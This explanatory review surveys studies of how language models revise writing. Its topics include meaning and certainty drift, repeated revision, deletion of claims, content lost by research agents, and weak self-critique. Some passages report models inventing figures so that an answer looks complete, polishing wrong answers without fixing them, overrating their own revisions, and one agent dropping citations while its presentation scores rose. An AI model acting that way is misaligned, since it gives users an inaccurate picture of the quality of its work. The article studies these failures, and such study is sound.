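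When a comment could be answered from the paper and general knowledge, GPT-4's edit was more thorough than the authors' in 31% of cases and less thorough in 19%. When the answer needed new data or other outside information, GPT-4's edit was more thorough in 19% of cases and less thorough in 40%. A model without the needed information can still write something that looks like an answer, for example by inventing figures.

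In a separate test that is more relevant to vague feedback, GPT-4 had to match comments to the edits that authors had made in response. It scored 40 out of 100 on comments that made a clear request but only 28 on indirect ones, such as "Only one dataset was used", which leave the reader to work out what the reviewer wants. Indirect comments were also harder for a human expert, whose score fell from 79 to 61, though that was still higher than GPT-4's score on clear requests.

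GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentages may not describe current models. The pattern is still easy to check for. If a revision answers a comment mostly in the comment's own words, it has probably added little.

### Rewording that changes the meaning

Models often change a text's meaning when they change its wording, although the distinction between surface edits and content edits assumes they can change the wording alone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare the models' revisions with the students'.

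The models received one of five instructions, ranging from expanding or completing the essay to making only minimal edits or correcting only the grammar.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars. In a revision that was supposed to correct only grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicts the student's conclusion. It kept that conclusion but removed the "perhaps".

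The models also changed how the essays sounded. After a general request to revise, they used 57% to 90% more adjectives than the draft and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any class of word by less than 5%. Asking for minimal edits helped only a little, as adjectives still rose by 40% to 87% and pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. The models removed personal touches too. One student had compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*, and Gemini replaced this with a sentence about futuristic fiction becoming reality.

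Abdulhai and colleagues compared vocabulary with a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word choice diverges. Most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48 after a general request, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

It is harder to tell how often the models changed an essay's argument and not just its style. The researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. But embeddings also reflect vocabulary and tone, so a large shift doesn't prove that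 the argument changed. The self-driving example shows that a model can reverse an essay's argument, but it doesn't show that this is typical.

In the grammar test, the models were told to correct only grammar but also saw the expert's comments, and such comments often deal with claims and evidence. A model that altered the argument may have been responding to them. But the essays' emotional tone shifted even further when the models revised without the comments, so specific feedback seems to have prevented more unwanted changes than it caused.

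Users may not mind the changes. In a second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Compared with people who wrote without it, those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. People who used the model mainly for information or advice reported no such loss. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may already have differed from the rest.

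### Losing a "may"

A much smaller change can alter how sure a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease without hedging. Such an edit keeps nearly all the content words, but it might lead a doctor to act on a finding they would otherwise have left alone.

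When asked only to paraphrase, the models changed the certainty expressed in 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences, depending on the model. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, and on radiology reports it lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

Using larger models from the same companies did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of radiology sentences, compared with 29% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

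A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, made these comparisons. People agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain (0.25 out of 1), so any single verdict is unreliable. But the judge's verdicts were closer to the average human opinion than a typical person's were, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single verdict.

Belem and colleagues also told the models to keep the meaning intact, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original level of certainty. With all three instructions, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the level of certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and increases became about as common as decreases. The instructions therefore corrected the models' tendency to increase certainty but left most of the individual distortions in place. A writer who chose "may" deliberately still needs to check that the revision keeps it.

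Repeated paraphrasing can make this worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share of radiology sentences that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

### Ten requests in a row

Users can ask a model to revise a text more than once, and some automated systems do this many times. To see how the text changes, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, ten times each, always starting from the latest version.

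To measure how much each revision changed, the researchers used normalised edit distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version:

distance = number of character edits ÷ length of the longer version

Changing "far more popular" to "much more popular" takes four single-character edits. Dividing by the 17 characters in the longer phrase gives a distance of 4/17, or about 0.24. The distance ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

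Wu and colleagues ran the experiment at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable next word, the average distance fell from 0.059 in the first revision to 0.0003 in the tenth. The first revision would change about 70 characters in a 1,200-character abstract. The tenth revision left 46 of the 50 abstracts unchanged.

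At the default temperature the text settled more slowly. The researchers fitted a curve to the average distances:

distance ≈ A × e^(−kt) + c

Here *t* counts the revisions, starting from 0. *A* is the part of the initial change that fades away, *k* is how fast it fades, and *c* is the amount of change that never goes away. The best fit had *A* = 0.0585, *k* = 0.923 and *c* = 0.0070. At that rate, the fading part shrinks by about 60% each round, and the curve gives distances of roughly 0.066, 0.030, 0.016 and 0.011 for the first four revisions. In a 1,200-character abstract, the remaining 0.007 is about eight characters, enough to move a comma or replace a word.

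The curve fits very well, but it has three adjustable numbers and only ten averages to match. Many processes that start fast and then level off would fit about as well. Wu and colleagues offer the curve as a compact description, not as a law.

The distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. In the 209-character library paragraph, changing the closing time from "nine" to "five" takes two character substitutions, a distance of about 0.01, but makes the library close four hours earlier. The researchers treat a text as practically stable when two revisions in a row each have a distance below 0.02 and barely change the word count. By that rule, the paragraph with the wrong closing time would count as stable.

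### Whether the tenth version is better

To find out whether the settled texts were good, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions each of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs. Gemini chose the last version every time. The table shows its average scores out of 5. A higher score for unnecessary change is worse.

| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical accuracy | Unnecessary change |
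|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| After one revision | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| After ten revisions | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Ten preferences out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, but they all come from one model judge and ten abstracts. The perfect scores are also hard to trust, because conciseness rose from 4.2 to 5.0 between the first revision and the tenth even though most of these texts barely changed after the first revision or two. Either a few small edits improved the texts a lot, or the judge's scores were biased towards a particular style.

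The drafts were already polished because they had been prepared for a competitive conference. The request was also much more specific than "improve this", with instructions for GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim, method and number, leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as possible, and avoid needless paraphrase and synonyms. A model that follows those instructions should soon make few changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong model can polish a finished text and then mostly stop changing it, but little evidence about how it would revise a rough draft with a gap in its argument.

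### Repetition without a stopping point

*The Mirror Loop* (2025) reports an experiment with a vaguer request on older and smaller models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model had to review and improve its last output for ten rounds, on tasks that included arithmetic, code and written explanations. Without outside information, the average edit distance fell from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the late ones. The drop was about 84% for Claude and 37% for Gemini.

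Accuracy did not rise over these rounds of revision. The models often made wrong answers tidier without correcting them, which is the clearest example here of a vague request changing the wording but not the substance.

The paper's formal hypothesis is stronger: each draft is a function of the previous draft and any outside evidence, and without evidence the new information per round shrinks towards zero. Ten rounds can't establish that. Even the late rounds changed more of the text than GPT-5.5's first revision of an abstract did, although the tasks and instructions differ too much for a close comparison. Edit distance is also a crude measure of information, because correcting a sum may take only one character.

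In some runs, the models received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation, a looked-up fact or the result of running code. The amount of change then rebounded by 28%, and the texts kept changing afterwards. This suggests that new information gives a model material for further revision. It doesn't show that the later drafts were more accurate, since larger changes can also make a text worse.

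Rewriting doesn't always settle on a single text either. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a range of models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in succession, the texts tended to alternate between two groups of similar versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. Switching between prompts or between models disturbed the pattern only slightly. The instruction probably explains much of the difference from the ICML abstracts, because paraphrasing requires new wording every time, while GPT-5.5 was allowed to leave sentences unchanged.

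Anyone who compares each version only with the previous one would see constant change in such a cycle and might take it for progress. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once the changes stay below a small threshold. That rule would work for a text that settles, but revision might never stop for one that alternates between versions. Comparing each new draft with all the earlier ones is safer, especially since models can fall into cycles even with exact feedback. Jiang and colleagues found this when models had to hit a word count.

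### Repeating a request that states a standard

Repetition worked better in experiments on moral self-correction, where a model revises an answer to make it less biased or offensive. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked models, for example, to make sure that an answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes, without saying where the fault was or whether there was one. They repeated the instruction for five or ten rounds, depending on the task.

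Scores rose and then levelled off on all six tasks, which also included resisting harmful requests and answering questions about images. On average, this took no more than six rounds. Multiple-choice answers usually settled after one round, while written text took longer. For example, toxicity fell over several rounds when the model had to avoid toxic language. Most of the language experiments used one small model with about 7 billion parameters, so other models may need a different number of rounds.

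To see how the instruction affected the model's internal activations, the researchers tracked them with a simple classifier trained to recognise toxic text. Repeating the instruction moved the activations away from toxicity until they stabilised. But when the researchers inserted an instruction to be immoral in rounds two, five and eight, the activations moved sharply back towards toxicity each time. The earlier good instructions did not prevent these shifts, so the stable result seems to depend on someone continuing to give them.

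Liu and colleagues see levelling off as desirable. It lets a user stop after a few rounds and lose little, but the answer can still be wrong, as the persistent errors in *The Mirror Loop* show.

The instruction probably worked because it gave the model a standard it could apply to its own text. A model can recognise an insult or a stereotype fairly well. But revision may have been unnecessary for some of these tasks. On social bias and on resisting harmful requests, later rounds did not improve on the first, in which the instruction accompanied the original question.

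## Deletion and loss of earlier content

A model can respond to "this isn't convincing" by deleting the unconvincing sentence. In one of the three revisions of the library paragraph, the model cut the claim about popularity. If models usually behaved this way, people who gave vague feedback would get shorter texts with less content.

### Why a model might delete

Supporting a claim often requires new facts, but deleting it does not. Deletion also resolves almost any complaint, whether the reader found the claim exaggerated, unclear or unsupported. It can even raise a text's accuracy score if the score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 8 of 10 claims, cutting the other two raises the score from 80% to 100% without telling the reader anything new.

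This is an inference rather than a finding, and there are arguments against it. A model has to identify a sentence as a possible problem before it can cut it, and vague feedback doesn't indicate which sentence that is. Some models also barely shorten a text even when told exactly how many words to delete.

None of the studies here directly tests whether models lose more content after vague feedback than after specific feedback. A direct test would give a model the same flawed draft with a vague complaint and with a specific one, then count the claims missing from each revision. Some of the studies measure what models cut or add after an open-ended request, some do so after specific feedback, and others measure lost content without separating deletion from other causes.

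### Whether texts get shorter

When models choose how to improve a document, they tend to add to it. Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025), in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to list improvements to 22 documents, such as memos, essays and instructions. The most common verbs in all three models' suggestions included "add", "include" and "explain". Expert editors who worked on five of the documents more often wanted to remove, rewrite or replace something. The comparison is a little uneven because the researchers discarded model suggestions that resembled earlier ones, which may have led the models to suggest more additions.

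The models then carried out their own suggestions, five at a time, for ten steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted the most text and received the lowest ratings from readers, even though it carried out the suggestions more accurately than the other two models.

*More is More* (2024) also found that most models preferred to add rather than remove, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to shorten summaries when they improved them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded documents in one study and shortened summaries in the other. The kind of text may matter more than any general habit, since a summary should be short.

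In *CLEAR* (2025), models that rewrote argumentative texts merged sentences and produced shorter versions with fewer premises (statements that support a claim). The researchers saw no large deletions or additions and concluded that the models mostly removed padding. That may be too generous, because premises are part of the argument, but the lower count doesn't show whether the models deleted premises or merged them with neighbouring ones.

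Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to correct summaries that contained statements the source document didn't support. A detector flagged the faulty sentences, a model explained each error and suggested a fix, and a model then revised the summary. The researchers classified 50 pieces of feedback from each of three models, sorting each piece by the kind of edit it suggested.

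| Suggested edit, percentage of feedback | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Insertion only | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Substitution only | 40 | 62 | 68 |
| A combination | 26 | 10 | 2 |
| No change | 20 | 2 | 4 |

Deleting an unsupported statement would often be appropriate, but the models seldom suggested deletion alone. They usually proposed replacing the faulty words with something the source document supported. The models had that document, so the correct information was easy to find. A user who complains about a cover letter may not have supplied a comparable source.

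During revision, summaries of about 53 words grew to 60 with GPT-4 and 63 with Llama 2 but shrank to 51 with Llama 3. Summaries of about 234 words shrank by 7% to 15% with all three models. On average, the models deleted 42 to 44 words from each long summary they edited. This count overstates how much content they removed, because replacing ten words with six counts as six substitutions and four deletions. But the main scores in this experiment measured whether a summary agreed with its source, not how much of the source it covered, so they would not reflect the loss of an accurate detail.

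All of that feedback was specific, but Wadhwa and colleagues also tried a vaguer instruction, which told the model to correct any factual inconsistencies without saying where they were or whether there were any. GPT-4 mostly responded by changing nothing rather than by deleting content. It left 66% of the short summaries and 87% of the long ones unchanged, although the detector had flagged about three quarters of the long ones. Some flagged summaries may not have needed correction, since the detector raises many false alarms (only 54% of the sentences it flagged in the short summaries were wrong), and the prompt asked for as few changes as possible.

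Some older programs for correcting facts shorten texts by removing the spans that a detector has marked or compressing the sentence around them. Their designers built them to do this, so they provide little evidence of how a chatbot responds to a vague complaint.

In these studies, summaries and arguments often get shorter when models revise them in response to open-ended requests, while other documents tend to grow. The studies therefore don't support the claim that models generally meet such requests by deleting. Length is also a poor guide to what a text has lost, because a revision can remove a claim and still add words.

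### Justified removal and loss

Removing a claim is sometimes right. For example, if a draft calls a library "far more popular" but nobody counted its visitors, a revision might cut the phrase or say only that the library hopes to attract more people. If the same revision also drops the closing time, which was correct and unquestioned, the reader loses accurate information. Telling these deletions apart requires knowing what evidence exists, and a model that sees only one paragraph often lacks that information.

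In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs to revise, taken from 20 computer science papers published before ChatGPT's release. Another model listed the claims in each paragraph and recorded whether the revision kept, strengthened, weakened, limited, retracted or dropped each one. A claim counted as retracted if the revised text explicitly denied it or said that nobody had shown it.

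The requests did not name any fault in the paragraph. When asked only to polish it, the models softened between 3% and 11% of the claims. When asked to make it hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, while no other model retracted more than 1%. In a further test, each model wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted between 11% and 25% of the claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

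These claims disappeared even as the paragraphs grew to two to three times their original length over three rounds of review and revision. In one paper, the claim that a network "has better stability properties" became "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". The revision added words but removed a result, so a word count would not reveal the loss.

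Two doctoral students compared 58 claims with the full papers to find out whether such retreats were justified. Most were claims that GPT-6 Astra had apparently retracted when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The students agreed that the model had changed 48 of them. Both considered 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary, and they didn't reach a shared verdict on the other 10. The warranted changes included all 20 to claims that both students thought overstated or contradicted, and the unnecessary ones included all four to claims that both thought well supported.

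A paper had found that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplified their articles more, and its readability scores confirmed this. In one of the unnecessary changes, the model replaced this finding with the statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The model had seen only one paragraph, so it couldn't check the rest of the paper.

A vague request to make a text withstand criticism can remove claims that deserved removal and a few that didn't. The retraction rates are rough because other models that tracked the claims often disagreed about which ones GPT-6 Astra had retracted, though they also found the most retractions in its revisions. Liao and colleagues chose the sample because it contained many apparent retractions, so it can't show what share of all changes is justified.

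### Measuring loss in long reports

A long report has more content to lose than a single paragraph. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Their test, Mr Dre, uses 266 questions from three existing collections. For each question, experts had written a list of criteria weighted by importance. The lists average between 13 and 26 items, depending on the collection.

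A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gives each criterion a score of 1 if the report covers it fully, 0.5 if it covers it partly and 0 if it doesn't cover it. From these scores, Chen and colleagues calculate three figures:

```
coverage           = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

incorporation rate = requested criteria now fully covered
                     ÷ all requested criteria

break rate         = criteria whose score fell
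                     ÷ criteria that scored above 0 before
```

(Some criteria describe content that a report should avoid, and the full formulas reverse the scoring for those.)

Suppose the town commissions a report on the library's evening hours, and a reader asks for a comparison with other towns. The five criteria have equal weight.

| Criterion | First report | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
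| Visitor numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Staff costs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opening times | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect on students | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison with other towns | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 70% | 60% |

The revision supplied what the reader requested, so the incorporation rate is 100%. But two of the four criteria that the first report had at least partly covered got worse, so the break rate is 50%. Coverage fell even though the agent followed the feedback. A break can also be a partial loss rather than a deletion. The section on students is gone, but the section on costs may only have become less complete.

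The agents received three kinds of feedback. The vaguest was "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." Format requests were for changes in presentation, such as adding a glossary or putting key terms in bold. Content requests, written in the voice of an ordinary user, were each for one thing the report lacked, such as an explanation of how a small, high-quality dataset can match a much larger one.

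### What the agents lost

Of the five agents, two were commercial products from OpenAI and Perplexity, one was an open system from LangChain that ran on small OpenAI models, and two, Tongyi DeepResearch and DR Tulu, used openly available models. The table gives break rates as percentages and changes in coverage as percentage points, averaged over the three collections of questions.

| Agent | Break rate, "reflect" | Break rate, format request | Break rate, content request | Coverage change, "reflect" | Coverage change, content request |
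|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.9 | 14.8 | 29.7 | −2.1 | −5.9 |
| Perplexity | 20.5 | 27.8 | 34.3 | −5.9 | −10.1 |
| LangChain | 8.5 | 23.9 | 38.6 | +3.6 | −8.5 |
| Tongyi | 9.9 | 23.2 | 31.5 | −0.3 | −5.0 |
| DR Tulu | 11.4 | 14.0 | 23.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

When asked to reflect, every agent damaged some of what its first report had covered, and only LangChain's added more than it lost. Coverage fell by a statistically significant amount only for OpenAI and Perplexity, so Tongyi and DR Tulu may just have replaced some good content with other good content.

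Content requests did more damage. The agents fully satisfied between 90% and 94% of them, but four of the five agents ended up with lower coverage than before. A user who checked only for the requested passage would usually find it and could easily miss the loss elsewhere.

Revisions lost content even when users asked only for a change in format. One user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The revision dropped a paragraph, and the rewritten passage no longer mentioned the software Palantir had developed for commercial customers.

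Chen and colleagues report in their abstract a loss of 16–28% of previously covered content. They don't explain the range, but it matches the range of the agents' averages over all three kinds of feedback. Elsewhere they average across agents for each kind of feedback, which gives 31% for content requests and 21% for format requests. The same calculation gives 13% for "reflect", the vaguest request, so the range in the abstract is too high for that request.

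The break rates look fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked the judge's scores before and after revision for 30 criteria it had marked as broken, and agreed with 96% of the scores. However, all 30 criteria came from format and content requests, and false alarms would matter more for "reflect", where breaks were rarer.

### Why specific requests did more damage

Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific target leads an agent to edit more aggressively and accidentally harm unrelated content. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain their finding that the break rate went down when the feedback asked for several missing things at once. If specific targets caused the damage, adding more targets should have increased it.

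When asked for new content, the agent may go back to its research and write a new report around the request instead of adding a passage to the old one. In one case, the feedback asked for more about the strengths of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original report had opened with a section on an earlier model, DeepSeek V3. The revised one opened with R1's architecture, cut the list of sources from 34 to 20 and dropped the in-text citations. A report rebuilt around one topic could easily lose others, while feedback that mentions several topics might lead the agent to keep more of the original. A bare request to reflect gives the agent less reason to start again. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how much of each report the agents rewrote, so this explanation is also untested, and they say the causes aren't fully clear.

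The number of separate claims in the reports is more consistent with agents replacing content than deleting it. After a content request, LangChain's agent had the highest break rate, but its reports grew slightly, from 62 claims to about 64. OpenAI's reports shrank from 64 claims to about 56. In general, though, an agent could have a high break rate without shortening its report.

Reflection broke less of the existing text than the other kinds of request, but it didn't reliably add missing content, so a reader who needs a missing item still has to ask for it. These results don't show that vague feedback is safer than specific feedback, because the three kinds of request differ in what they ask for as well as in how much they specify. A fair comparison would request the same missing item once vaguely and once precisely.

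### Lost citations and lost corrections

When Perplexity's agent was asked to reflect, 68% of its revised reports contained no citations. The average number of claims in a report fell from about 153 to 123, while the number with a citation fell from about 126 to 25. Its presentation scores rose by 2.5 to 6 points, even though the loss of citations made the reports harder to check and less trustworthy.

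Comparing only the claims would miss this kind of loss. It was unusually large, but citations also became less reliable in most of the other agents' revisions. After every kind of feedback, for example, OpenAI's agent had fewer claims that its sources supported.

Later rounds could also undo earlier repairs. On a smaller set of 75 questions, Chen and colleagues sent a new content request after each draft until there were four drafts. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of requests in the second draft, but its fourth draft fully covered only 66% of all requests so far, even though the earlier ones were still in the conversation for it to reread. Coverage by the OpenAI, LangChain and DR Tulu agents rose gradually, and their average break rate fell from 33% to 21%. Repeating "reflect" instead of asking for content tended to lower coverage and citation quality further.

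More detailed instructions and a separate revising model reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. A stronger underlying model may also help. On ten questions, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 had a break rate of 4.6% after "reflect" and 19.1% after a content request. Ten questions are too few for a firm comparison, and all these agents used models that are at least a year old.

### Losses when the instructions are clear

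Documents can lose content even when the feedback is not vague. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks with fully specified instructions. The tasks came from 52 fields of work, including accounting, music notation and recipes.

Each instruction in the study had a counterpart that reversed it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one ledger ordered by date. If the model made no mistakes, the final ledger would match the original, so a program can measure the damage without a human-written correct answer. Each test strung together ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

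After 20 edits, the documents scored 80.9% for similarity to the original with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% with GPT-5.4. These were the three strongest models in the test, and their average loss was about 25%. The average loss across all 19 models was about 50%.

The program compares the parts that matter in each type of document, so losing a quarter of the score doesn't mean losing a quarter of the words. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe loses many points, while reordering the ingredients loses none. To separate deletion from other damage, Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ingredients and steps before and after each round trip. They attributed any fall in the number to deletion and the remaining damage to corruption, meaning content that was present but wrong. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models mostly corrupted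 it. The method probably undercounts deletion somewhat, because a model that drops one ingredient and invents another leaves the total unchanged.

If this pattern holds for ordinary prose, checking that a strong model kept every section won't be enough, because the greater risk is that it changed a number or name within one.

Round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for around 80% or more of each model's total loss. The stronger models had fewer of these failures, but 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's tests and 55% of GPT-5.4's still included at least one by the end. Someone who found the first few edits perfect could easily stop checking too soon.

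The 25% figure doesn't apply directly to requests like "make this stronger". Splitting and merging a ledger is a different task from improving an argument, and each edit was made in a new session, so the model couldn't look back at the original as it could in an ordinary chat. Scores also depended heavily on the type and size of the document. Most models handled Python code without loss, and GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Newer models may also do better, since GPT-4o, an older model in the same test, scored only 14.7%.

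## Judging drafts and revisions

A model that revises its own draft unaided has to judge the text twice, first to find something to fix and then to decide whether the new version is better. If its criticism of the draft is poor, it may improve a minor point and leave the main fault alone. Poor judgement of the new version may lead it to replace a good draft with a worse one, or to keep revising because it wrongly judges that the text is improving. Researchers run a similar risk when they use a model to decide which revision is better.

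### Specific criticism that misses the main fault

Feedback written by a model is usually specific to the text, but it often doesn't address the text's worst problem. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged each of 326 short stories in three ways. They translated the story into German and back ten times (which garbled some of the wording), swapped two neighbouring sentences, or deleted a sentence. Eight models then gave feedback on the original and damaged stories, and three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The table gives average ratings, from 0 to 1, for two of the strongest models.

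| Question about the feedback | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Is the suggestion specific to this story? | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Would following it improve the story? | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Would it fix the story's biggest problem? | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Would it repair the planted damage? | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Averaged over all eight models, the rating for repairing the damage was 0.58 for garbled wording but only 0.37 for a deleted sentence and 0.38 for swapped ones. Garbled wording is visible on the page, but a reader may not notice that a sentence is missing. When the raters wrote their own feedback, they commented more often than the models on spelling, grammar and coherence, and less often on style and on adding or removing information.

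A model that revises from such feedback may improve the text without fixing its main problem. For the library paragraph, the comment "say what hot food the café serves" is specific, and following it might make the paragraph livelier, but the claim about popularity would still have no evidence.

Models were also poor at recognising when a story needed no changes. They were told to call a story "perfect as-is" if they saw no problems. In a revision loop, a false "perfect" ends the process with the fault still in place. Only a quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that called stories perfect at random would be right about 25% of the time. GPT-4's "perfect" stories were undamaged 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5's 29%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's figure was 52%, but it called only 7% of stories perfect. These figures are a rough guide, because an undamaged story can still have faults and the raters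 barely agreed on which stories were perfect (0.15 out of 1).

The wording of the request mattered too. Models did worst when Rashkin and colleagues asked them to spot the one problem in the story, with a rating of 0.44 for fixing the biggest problem. With a request for a bulleted list that mentioned categories such as fluency and coherence, they scored 0.72. Part of the difference is probably that longer lists are more likely to include the main fault. But longer lists also give the reviser more minor points to act on, and each extra edit can do harm. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may choose their criticisms better.

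Small models sometimes fail to give specific feedback. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models wrote themselves hints before retrying a problem, and their accuracy rose by an average of 4.4%, but the researchers found many of the hints too general, illogical or empty. Imperfect criticism can still be better than none. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that a separate criticism step improved revision in most of its tests. It raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 44.9% to 47.2% on a set of olympiad problems.

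### Overrating its own work

A model that grades its own drafts tends to mark them generously, and its marks can become less reliable as revision goes on. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured this tendency, which they call self-bias:

self-bias = average of (the model's score for its own text − the true score)

A positive number means that the model overrates its work. The researchers had six models translate sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then criticise and revise the translations for up to ten rounds. A model kept a revision only if it scored the new version higher than the old one. A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five, to a minimum of −25.

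Most of the experiment used an automatic measure in place of the true score, but a graduate student also scored 50 of three models' Yoruba translations at each stage. The table shows self-bias measured against those human scores.

| Model | First translation | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

GPT-4's scores were too high at first by the equivalent of one or two major errors per translation, and they were too high by about three after ten rounds. None of the three models' translations had measurably improved according to the human scores.

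In one Yoruba sentence, a speaker says that some mice that used to be diabetic no longer are. GPT-4's first translation reversed the change, saying that four healthy rats had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. Two revisions later it read, "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes." The human rater still gave it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect score, treating its surface edits as corrections. Over the ten rounds of revision, the models' translations did improve in ways other than accuracy, becoming more fluent and easier to understand on an automatic measure.

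The Communications of the ACM news article about this research, *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, compares self-bias to narcissism. It quotes Liangming Pan, one of the researchers, as saying that the bias gets "stronger and stronger" with more rounds. But part of this growth probably comes from the rule of always keeping the version with the highest score. If a judge's scores contain errors, this rule tends to select versions that the judge overrates, even if it doesn't favor its own writing. Another test by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.75 when it scored a single translation of its own, but 20.9 for the translation it picked as the best of 32.

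A preference for their own style might explain why the models overrated their first translations, which selection can't explain. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated another system's translations, but after paraphrasing them, they rated the results more generously relative to their true quality.

Outside feedback largely solved the problem. A program with access to the correct translation marked the place, type and severity of each error but did not supply the correction. With this feedback, all three models' translations improved over five rounds. In the example with the mice, the score human raters gave GPT-4's translation rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. Larger models were less biased. Llama 2 70B's self-bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the 7B and 13B versions' kept growing.

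### Missing an error in its own reply

A model may also overlook an error that it would correct if somebody else had made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. When the answer came from the user, the model corrected it. When the answer stood in its own reply, the model simply ended its turn. Tsui calls the difference between the two conditions a blind spot:

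blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in its own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's messages but only 20 of 100 in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without built-in reasoning. The test covered trivial questions, school mathematics with planted errors, and harder mathematics with errors made by other models.

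Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B reached the right answer in its own replies only 4.5% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised that to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it scored with reasoning on. These models could evidently correct the error but didn't start checking on their own.

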